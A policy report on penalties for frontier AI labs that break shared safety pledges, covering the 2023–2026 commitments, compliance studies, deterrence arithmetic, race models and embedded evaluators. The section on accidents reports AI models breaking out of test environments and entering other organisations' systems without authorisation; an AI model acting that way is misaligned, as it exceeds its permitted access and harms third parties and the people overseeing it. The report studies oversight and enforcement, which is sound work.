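# Designing penalties for AI labs that break shared safety commitments

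## What the labs have promised and what follows now if they break a promise

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Frontier labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which compete hard for customers, staff and investors. Since 2023 these companies have also made shared safety promises. In this report, a pledge is a safety commitment that several competing labs have made in common, whether or not it is legally binding. A lab that has joined a pledge is a signatory, and a competing lab that has not is an outsider. A signatory commits a breach when it does something the pledge rules out or fails to do something the pledge requires.

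The most recent pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("the Accord"), which President Donald Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. It sets no penalty for a signatory that ignores it and names nobody who could impose one. The same is true of the earlier pledges.

### Why a lab may break a pledge it wants kept

Suppose two labs have each promised to test every new model for eight weeks before using or selling it. Both would rather both test than neither, since a serious accident at either lab would bring lawsuits and harsh regulation on both. But a lab that skips the tests gains an eight-week lead if its rival keeps the promise, and avoids falling eight weeks behind if its rival skips too. Each lab therefore has a reason to skip whatever the other does, so both may skip, even though both would prefer that both test. Economists call this a collective-action problem,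 and the two-player version the prisoner's dilemma. The problem is harder with more labs, because a lab that skips keeps the whole lead while the added risk falls on every lab and on the public.

Within a few days of each other in September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all said that AI development needed to slow down. Any of them could have slowed down alone. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), industry proposals depended on mutual collaboration and to some extent on government, but domestic and foreign competition, the pursuit of profit and resistance from Trump stood in the way of coordination. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI had postponed its sale past the end of the year.

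The incentive to cheat may be weaker than the eight-week story makes it seem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that responsible conduct also wins rewards, a dynamic he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks recruits who joined because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Amodei writes that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He reports that similar effects sometimes occur among customers and in the media. This is one chief executive's account of his own company, and he grants that commercial pressure in the other direction is "very real". The mechanism also works only for practices that outsiders can see, such as publishing test results, so nobody can use it to reward or punish a lab for tests it quietly cut short.

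A second complication matters more for the design of penalties. A lab that takes the danger seriously may be willing to keep the pledge as long as it is sure the others will too. Such a lab needs assurance rather than deterrence, and a penalty that visibly binds its rivals provides some. Two of the policy changes described below, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, look more like the conduct of labs that lacked this assurance than of labs trying to cheat.

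### The pledges from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, seven companies made the first common pledge, a set of eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to have models tested inside and outside the company before release, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. Eight more companies joined that September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reports that Apple joined the 15 earlier signatories the following July. The Biden administration left office in January 2025, and no other party had an obvious interest in checking whether the companies kept their promises.

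In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out the company's own thresholds for intolerable risk, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

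Some labs had already written such frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. Each company wrote its own framework and can change it alone. The Seoul signatories all committed to having a framework, but each decides what goes into its own. This makes breaches harder to punish, because a signatory can weaken its own framework and still meet the shared commitment.

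### The Accord of September 2026

The Accord runs to two pages, one of them signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of Musk's SpaceX) and Nvidia, whose main business is the chips on which the others train their models. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

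1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developers intended) during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they bring to light.
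3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of these people and sees to it that the company fixes what they find.

The text uses "should" throughout, although the signatories did commit themselves to the measures and agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. It adds that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but it creates no new legal requirement. Auditors report their findings to a committee of the company's own board, with no duty to publish them. If an auditor reported that one signatory's controls had failed, the other five would have no right to be told.

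The document is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. When asked about misuse of models, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch offenders. Duball points out that he did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive the public and is therefore the federal agency most likely to pursue a company for breaking a promise.

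Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the Accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself will reduce the harm. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the Accord a start. Both camps' complaints raise much the same problem for designing penalties, since even a self-regulating group needs some way to deal with a member that does not regulate itself.

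The September text had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and the White House published them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments, which appear below with the leeway their wording allows.

| Deadline | Commitment | What the wording leaves open |
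|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The dates in the timeline, which the lab picks |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How strict the minimum is |
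| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors, as a board committee, to go over the company's compliance | Whether the committee meets, since the duty is only to try |

These are the first terms of the Accord that a lab could plainly miss, because they set a deadline of December 31 for hiring an auditor. The pledges are still voluntary, so under the Accord a lab that misses the deadline will owe only an explanation to the White House and perhaps to reporters.

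Microsoft and Amazon had both made the 2023 commitments and signed at Seoul, but neither signed the Accord. No Chinese developer signed it either. Any penalty that delays a signatory or costs it money therefore helps companies that did not sign, including rich ones such as Microsoft and Amazon, and Chinese developers beyond the reach of American law.

### The waiting period that Amodei proposed

In the November essay, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access to a lab), speed limits, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limits would govern how fast a lab may go, which testing and auditing do not settle. They are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build successively better models and people are less and less able to follow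 the process.

One form of speed limit is a waiting period, a fixed time after a new model is trained during which the lab may not use it to build more capable models. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic meanwhile began a trial of a 14-day wait, one of several voluntary steps it hopes to formalise over time.

The waiting period is a useful test case for penalties because the rule is easy to state and the gain from breaking it is fairly easy to estimate. A lab that must wait 60 days but starts using its new model internally on day 20 gains 40 days of use that its rivals did not have. Most safety duties offer no such measure; nobody can say how many days a lab gained by running an inadequate biosecurity test. But a breach of the waiting period would be hard to detect because it would take place inside the company, where no customer would notice it.

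The waiting period is not currently a pledge. The Accord does not contain it, Congress has not enacted it, and Anthropic can end its 14-day trial at any time without wronging any other lab. It would become a pledge if rival labs adopted it together.

### How well the labs have kept their word

The best evidence on the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which used a detailed rubric to grade all 16 companies on the eight commitments, based on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

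The researchers could grade only what companies disclosed, so a zero on security may mean that a company protects its model weights badly, or that it protects them well and keeps the details private, which is a reasonable security policy. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept its promises, but weaker evidence of how often companies have broken them. A penalty based on these scores would fall hardest on the companies that disclose the least.

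Outsiders can check at least whether each company that signed the Seoul pledge has published a safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 survey by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, found that twelve of the twenty signatories had done so. The other eight had no published framework about ten months after the deadline, although a few of them were not building frontier models and may have thought the requirement had little relevance to them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, also from 2025, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. A low score shows that a framework is thin but does not by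 itself show a breach, because the pledge never required companies to meet the standards of safety-critical industries.

Individual cases give a better idea of what happens when a lab falls short.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling the early release experimental, and published the first safety documentation about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. No institution was responsible for deciding who was right, and the dispute went no further.

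xAI published a draft framework in time for the Paris summit and said it would bring out a revised version within three months. It took six. In the interval, in July 2025, the company released Grok 4, then its most capable model, with no safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it by name. Five days after the release the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for four AI companies, and xAI was one of the four. The safety report and the finished framework appeared in August. Public criticism may have hastened them. It plainly did not cost xAI its largest prospective customer.

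OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanied its models. A spokesperson said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. That may well have been correct, but OpenAI itself had decided which models counted as frontier models. Any pledge that applies to "frontier models" without defining them lets each signatory exempt its own models in the same way.

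The heaviest consequence on record followed a promise that one lab had made alone. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of highly capable AI. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that the team had never received close to that share. By then both of its leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and he joined Anthropic. Losing senior people to a competitor is a serious setback in a business where a few hundred researchers matter a great deal. It happened because insiders knew about the shortfall and were free to leave, not because of anything in the promise itself.

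No other signatory imposed a penalty in any of these cases, and no government fined anyone for the broken promise. California has since introduced fines for large developers that fail to follow their own published frameworks, but the rule does not cover the pledges the labs share.

### A broken pledge, an accident and a change of policy

Three different things tend to go under the name of broken promises, and a penalty scheme that confuses them will punish the wrong conduct.

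The first is an actual breach, in which a lab did not do something the pledge required. The clearest example is a Seoul signatory's continued failure to publish its framework after the deadline.

An accident is harm or loss of control that the lab did not intend. There were several in the summer of 2026. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from what were meant to be test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. The best known involved Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and OpenAI now faces a class action over it in a California court. The plaintiffs rely on a computer-fraud statute and argue that the model's autonomy does not excuse the company. Because ordinary law protects the injured party, a lab can face legal consequences for an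 accident even though no law enforces its safety pledges.

An accident may still be evidence of a breach. Duball summarises a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face hack and that the company ignored them. If a pledge requires working controls and a lab was told that its controls did not work, an investigation ought to start with the accident. The Accord makes accidents even harder to separate from breaches because it asks companies to "ensure" that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Taken literally, that makes every such incident a failure to comply, however careful the lab was. Penalising labs on that reading would give them a strong reason to keep incidents quiet. Under such a rule, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI might not have made the disclosures on which everyone else's knowledge of the problem largely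 depends.

The remaining category is a lawful change of policy. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to hold back a model unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that such one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. Both companies announced their changes openly and had kept the right to make them. Critics fairly objected that the safeguards had become weaker, but neither company had deceived anyone. It is debatable whether Anthropic's new policy still meets the Seoul promise not to deploy a model above its risk threshold, and there is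 again no one to settle the question.

Both changes also show the collective-action problem among labs that had tried to bind themselves. Each lab made a promise alone, watched its rivals, and then made the promise conditional on what they did. Punishing such a change afterward would mostly teach companies to promise less. A pledge can address changes in advance by requiring notice and keeping the old rule in force for some months after the notice.

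Other groups of rivals have gone further than the labs in punishing their own members. Sports leagues with spending caps take away points or testing time, which are penalties on competitive standing because they worsen the offender's position against its rivals. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states, and the price-fixing cartels that competition authorities have broken up relied on retaliation, in which the other members also stop complying to hurt the offender. Some of them also made cheats pay back what they had gained. Self-regulatory bodies, which an industry runs or funds to set rules for its members, levy fines, hold deposits that a member can forfeit, and sometimes use exclusion, the loss of membership or of a supply, service or market that the members control. They also publish breaches and ratings, a disclosure penalty that relies on customers, staff, investors, insurers and officials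 to react. All of these penalties depend on someone detecting the violation, which is why competition authorities offer leniency, a reduced penalty or immunity, to the first participant who reports one. Because the frontier labs are competitors, competition law limits which of these methods they may agree on with each other.

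## Work out how large a penalty must be

A penalty deters a breach if the lab expects to lose at least as much from the penalty as it gains from the breach. The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats offending as a choice like any other: people offend when they expect to gain more by it than by using their time and money in some other way. For a lab that cares only about the average outcome, this gives a simple condition:

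detection probability × penalty ≥ gain from the breach

The detection probability is the chance that someone finds and proves a given breach. Stigler (1974) notes in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters about as well as a certain loss of $100. The condition assumes that the lab keeps its gain from the breach. If the enforcer takes that gain back, the amount counts towards the penalty.

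Becker's condition leaves out a problem that matters a great deal in a race. By the time someone proves the breach, the lab may have gone bankrupt, left the pledge, or become so important to its government that no official will touch it. It may also have built such a lead that the penalty no longer hurts. The condition therefore needs another factor, the chance that the penalty still bites:

detection probability × chance that the penalty still bites × penalty ≥ gain from the breach

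### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A lab with $50 billion in yearly revenue has promised to wait 60 days before using a new model. It starts using the model on the first day instead and gains $2 billion, about a quarter of its revenue over 60 days. It has a 50% chance of being caught.

To deter the breach, the fine must be $4 billion, which is the $2 billion gain divided by the 0.5 chance of detection. A fine of 3% of turnover (a later section gives the caps in actual statutes) would be $1.5 billion. The lab would expect to pay $0.75 billion and would come out $1.25 billion ahead on average. Even if every breach were detected, this fine would not deter the lab, because $1.5 billion is less than the gain.

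The enforcer could instead delay the lab. The breach gained the lab 60 days, so if the chance of detection is 50%, the delay must last 120 days. The table shows how both penalties grow as the chance of detection falls.

| Detection probability | Chance that the penalty still bites | Smallest fine that deters | Share of yearly revenue | Shortest delay that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | $4 billion | 8% | 120 days |
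| 50% | 80% | $5 billion | 10% | 150 days |
| 25% | 80% | $10 billion | 20% | 300 days |
| 10% | 80% | $25 billion | 50% | 750 days |

If only 10% of violations are detected, neither penalty is realistic. A two-year delay would probably put a frontier lab out of business, and few enforcers would impose one. When outsiders can barely check whether labs are keeping a pledge, better checking should come before a larger penalty.

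### Why a delay needs no estimate of the gain

The fine depends on the $2 billion figure, which nobody can measure well. The lab itself may not know the true amount, and it has an incentive to understate it.

The required delay does not depend on how much a day's head start is worth. Suppose it is worth v dollars. Then 60 days of early use bring in 60 × v, and a delay of D days costs D × v. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected penalty at least equals the gain when 0.5 × D × v ≥ 60 × v. The v cancels, so the delay must be at least 120 days. If a day turns out to be worth twice the estimate, the $4 billion fine would have to double, but the 120-day delay would not have to change.

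Estimates of the gain could easily be wrong by much more than that. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for commercial leadership. In its main scenario, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. By that formula, a lab two months ahead of two evenly matched rivals has about a 37% chance of winning, up from 33%. The increase is worth about $2 billion if the prize is $60 billion, and about $34 billion if the prize is $1 trillion. Gan chose the multiplier to make the model reproduce an assumed racing speed, so it is not a measurement. But most of the uncertainty comes from the size of the prize, which is also unknown.

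The delay cancels the gain from the breach only if a day is worth as much during the delay as it was during the breach. If one lab has taken a large lead in the meantime, losing a day may matter little to it. A head start can also compound, because a lab that uses its new model to build the next one may be more than 60 days ahead when the breach is discovered. An enforcer would have to add days to account for this, and would have to use its judgement to decide how many.

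If the penalty is a further period in which the lab may not use its model internally, a lab that hid the first breach can try to hide another. Everyone can see a delayed public release, but a day of delayed release is not quite equivalent to a day of early internal use, so the penalty only roughly matches the gain.

Becker points out that a fine does little harm to society overall, because others receive what the offender pays, whereas imprisonment harms both the offender and the public. A forced delay is closer to imprisonment, since the lab's customers have to wait too. But if the lab broke its pledge by moving too fast, slowing it down was part of the pledge's purpose.

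### When retaliation is enough

Labs may not need an outside enforcer if each expects that its own breach would lead the others to breach. Suppose the labs choose whether to comply in each round, which might be one generation of models. A lab earns 16 in a round if it breaches alone, 10 if everyone complies and 4 if everyone breaches. After any breach, all the labs breach in every later round.

Let w be the weight a lab puts on the next round, so that a payoff of 10 one round from now is worth 10 × w today. Complying for ever is worth 10/(1 − w). Breaching is worth 16 now and 4 in every later round, or 16 + 4w/(1 − w). Complying is at least as good when:

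w ≥ (lone breach − mutual compliance) / (lone breach − mutual breach) = (16 − 10) / (16 − 4) = 0.5

A patient lab with a weight of 0.9 passes this test easily. But the weight must also allow for the chance that the next round never comes because somebody has already won. A 30% chance of that lowers the weight to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is still enough, but a 50% chance lowers it to 0.45, and cooperation fails. The break-even chance is about 44%.

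Retaliation is therefore weakest near the end of a race, when a lead is worth most. Stigler notes that repeated offences raise the chance of getting caught, so offenders have a reason to commit a few large ones. A lab that reasoned this way would keep its commitments for years, then break them to build the one model that might decide the race.

An outside penalty can deter a breach when the prospect of losing future cooperation is too weak to do so. If a lab gives the next round a weight of 0.45, an expected penalty of about 1.1 on a lone breach makes compliance the better choice again. If there is no next round, the expected penalty must be 6, the whole gain from the breach, which is Becker's condition. These figures hold only if the other labs can tell when a breach has occurred; cartels have fallen into price wars over ambiguous signals, as the section on retaliation describes.

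The other labs must also discover a violation in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out how long they might have, for two countries that agree to pause AI development. In its example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other never responds. A secret advance stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32%, a threshold of the same form as the one for w. This threshold is low, but it only removes the incentive to cheat, and a country that cheated anyway would still avoid timely discovery 68% of the time.

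The longer the pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to catch a breach. Because both countries keep adding computing power, a secret programme would catch up in 12 months if it began at the start of the pause, but in 5.7 months if it began two years in. Inspectors would then have to find breaches about twice as fast, and at some point the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months, or after 14.8 if restarting development takes one month once a breach is discovered. The payoffs are invented, so these dates are only illustrations. The time limit on detection matters for labs too, perhaps more so, because closely matched rivals have less time to detect a breach. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

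### What formal models of AI races add

Researchers have studied sanctions less than detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, does not specify how to respond to a detected violation or what would make that response an effective deterrent. Several models of AI races are relevant to this question.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is one of the earliest models of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team can go faster by skimping on safety. The danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, it also grows as the teams learn more about each other. Each team chooses only once, so teams can't punish each other for skimping.

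*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers similar evidence. Players raced in pairs, and in each round they chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps that also earned more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, but winners who had played unsafely risked a setback. Falling behind led players to choose unsafe moves. A penalty that slows a lab down also puts it behind, so the lab may then need closer monitoring than before. However, the experiment is only weak evidence about penalties, because the players had made no pledge and faced no sanctions.

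Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that knowing about a rival can help. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The only punishment for racing is that the other firm starts racing too.

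A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Both firms can keep pace with safety research indefinitely only if the effective disaster rate, a summary of the risk they would run by racing, is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Below that level, each firm does better in a race, so the threat of a race deters neither firm and only an outside penalty could help. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, restraint and racing are both stable. The outcome then depends on what each firm expects of the other, so assurance matters more than deterrence.

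Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them. A firm that speeds up in secret gains a lead equal to the lag multiplied by (1 − g), so a four-month lag with g at 0.5 gives it two months. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint survives only if the lag is short enough, and embedded evaluators would shorten it. The conflict with Armstrong and colleagues is about what a lab can do with knowledge of its rivals. That knowledge supports restraint if the lab can respond to a breach, but makes matters worse if the lab can only speed up.

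Gan applies his model of racing labs to the Accord and concludes that it will not slow them down. In the model, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes them 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure he takes from a published scenario. Under a common speed rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If only one lab kept to that slower pace, the others would cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the world would get 27% of the benefit of the common rule. A voluntary speed pledge would not hold either, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. But each lab in the model chooses one research share and sticks to it, so the labs cannot retaliate. His result is therefore a reason to attach penalties to a speed pledge,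 but it is weak evidence on whether a pledge with penalties would hold.

### When sanctions do harm

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models an AI development race that includes sanctions. In each round, developers choose between safe work, which is slower and costs more, and unsafe work. The winner takes a large prize, but a disaster may wipe out the winnings of a developer that ignored safety. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns more. A safe developer can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down in the next round, though this also slows its own progress.

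The effect depends on the risk of disaster. The table gives the ranges when unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work.

| Risk of disaster from unsafe work | Without sanctions | With sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Developers mostly choose safety | Safety still prevails |
| 33% to 78% | Most choose unsafe work, though all would do better if all were safe | Unsafe work declines |
| Below 33% | Most choose unsafe work, and as a group they gain from it | Cheap, powerful sanctions suppress useful development |

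In the middle range, strong sanctions help even when they slow the punisher as much as the offender. Copying the rival's last move does not help, although it works well in many other repeated games, because a developer that waits for an unsafe move before making its own loses ground it never recovers.

Han and colleagues also tried a rule under which unsafe developers are sometimes caught and lose that round's income. This did not change their results, because in a short race for a large prize, speed matters far more than the income earned each round. This favours penalties that slow developers down, or fines comparable in size to the prize.

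The harm in the bottom row depends on the model's assumptions that only the careless developer suffers from a disaster and that welfare includes only the developers' payoffs. If the public bears part of the damage, fewer fast, risky projects are worth having, so sanctions do harm in fewer cases.

Later work on the same model looks at sanctions that apply only to developers who break a promise to be safe. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) considers punishment by the wronged competitor and by a third party outside the race. When competitors are responsible for punishment, some keep their own promises but leave the punishing to others. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), sanctions tied to a commitment considerably reduce unsafe behaviour in the middle range without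 suppressing useful development in the low-risk range. A penalty for breaking a pledge is a sanction of this kind, but a lab can avoid it by not signing the pledge.

### Why the largest penalty is not the best one

There are several reasons not to design a pledge around enormous fines and very little detection. Becker's reasoning seems to support that design if offenders are indifferent to risk, because detection costs money and setting a larger fine costs almost nothing extra.

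Offenders may not be indifferent to risk. Becker shows that people who like risk respond more to a percentage increase in the chance of conviction than to the same percentage increase in the punishment, and he cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States that usually found this pattern. Those studies concern individual criminals, but a lab losing a winner-take-all race may also be willing to gamble.

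Insolvency limits how much a fine can deter. If the lab in the example could pay only $3 billion before going bankrupt, a $4 billion fine would deter no better than a $3 billion one, and the expected cost of $1.5 billion would be less than the gain. The enforcer would have to raise the chance of detection to 67% or use a penalty other than money. A long delay can also bankrupt a lab that depends on investors who expect rapid progress.

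Enforcers may also refuse to impose a severe penalty. Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high, and that English courts rarely carried out the death penalty for less serious crimes even when the law provided for it. If doubling a fine from $4 billion to $8 billion halves the chance that anyone imposes it, the lab's expected loss stays the same. Enforcers are most likely to refuse when they are also the lab's customers, as the US government is for several frontier labs.

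Applying the maximum penalty to every breach also removes any reason to stop at a small one. Stigler's example is a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 and so might as well steal $5,000. Similarly, if a lab faces 150 days of delay for starting one day early, it may as well start 60 days early. Setting the penalty in proportion to the days gained avoids this. If there is a 50% chance of detecting a breach and an 80% chance that the penalty then takes effect, the lab should lose 2.5 days for every day it gained. That comes to 150 days for starting 60 days early and 2.5 days for starting one day early.

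Finally, enforcers make mistakes. Stigler observes that convicting innocent people weakens deterrence, because obeying the law then protects people less. Deterrence depends on the difference between a lab's chance of punishment if it breaches and its chance if it complies. Suppose the enforcer punishes 50% of labs that breach the waiting period and, by mistake, 10% of labs that observe it. The fine must then be $2 billion divided by 0.4, or $5 billion, even if a punished lab is certain to pay it. A lab that complies would expect to lose $0.5 billion in every waiting period, and might reasonably decide not to sign.

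## Define a breach, find it and judge it

The chance of detection can be 50% only if somebody knows what a breach looks like, can see one and has the authority to declare it. If any of these is missing, the chance is zero and no fine or delay is large enough to deter a breach. The Accord leaves all three largely to the signatories and the auditors they hire.

### What would prove a breach

The table sorts pledges by how much a lab could still dispute once the facts came out, starting with the least.

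| Kind of pledge | Example | Proof of a breach | What the lab can still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated duty | Hire an external auditor by 31 December | No signed contract on 1 January | Whether the firm it hired counts as an auditor |
| Limit on something countable | Wait 60 days; spend at most 15% of computing power on capabilities research | The lab's computer logs | When the clock started; which work counts |
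| Limit on a measured capability | Train no model that passes a set score | Test results | Whether the score reflects what the model can do |
| Judgement | Keep adequate safeguards | Expert opinion | Almost everything |

A duty with a deadline is the easiest to enforce, but a lab can meet it by hiring a weak auditor. Illinois will face this problem on a larger scale. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a law that the state's governor signed in July will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries. Anyone can easily check that a summary exists, but it takes another auditor to judge whether the audit was good.

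Limits on a capability look equally precise, but labs may be able to get around them. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own figures. He called perplexity an excellent research tool but named three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that perplexity does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a lab could respect the limit and keep making its models more capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a lab could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the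 letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit. They still think perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe.

Pledges that depend on judgement are the hardest to enforce, and much of what matters for safety rests on them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, finds the labs' claims about risk "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove cleanly. When METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report from February, it judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised the size, wording and framing of a staff survey the report relied on. But a weak argument for low risk does not prove that the risk was high, so a tribunal would still have had to decide whether it was. The European Union's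 code of practice for general-purpose AI is similarly imprecise. It calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that it does not specify what this means in practice.

A drafter can replace part of a judgement with requirements that are easy to check. Instead of "adequate safeguards", a pledge could require a lab to have an outside team spend 20 working days trying to defeat its safeguards, and to publish the results before release. A lab could do both and still release a dangerous model. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from a forecasting group, faces the same trade-off. The group would ideally limit risk directly, for instance to less than 1% existential risk per month, as estimated by outside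 assessors. It concedes that labs would press the assessors for low estimates and that a government could use the estimates against a company it disliked. Limits on computing power are a cruder guide to risk, but they apply to every lab equally.

### Evaluators inside the lab

Outsiders cannot see a breach of the waiting period, so someone inside the lab has to check for one. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that preceded the one on legislation, proposed embedding evaluators in every frontier lab. They would check whether the lab was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and cited the regulators who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

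In October Anthropic let six METR employees into the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the company, gives the publication terms. Anthropic cannot veto a METR report, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

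Redaction can still remove most of the key evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators stated their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from this assessment, far more than the categories it announced in October would cover. The work began in August, so an earlier agreement may have governed it.

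Redactions are a bigger problem in a dispute about a pledge than in a research report, because rival labs have to trust a verdict without being able to read the reasons for it. One remedy is to show an adjudicator the full evidence in confidence and tell the other signatories only which rule the lab broke and by how much.

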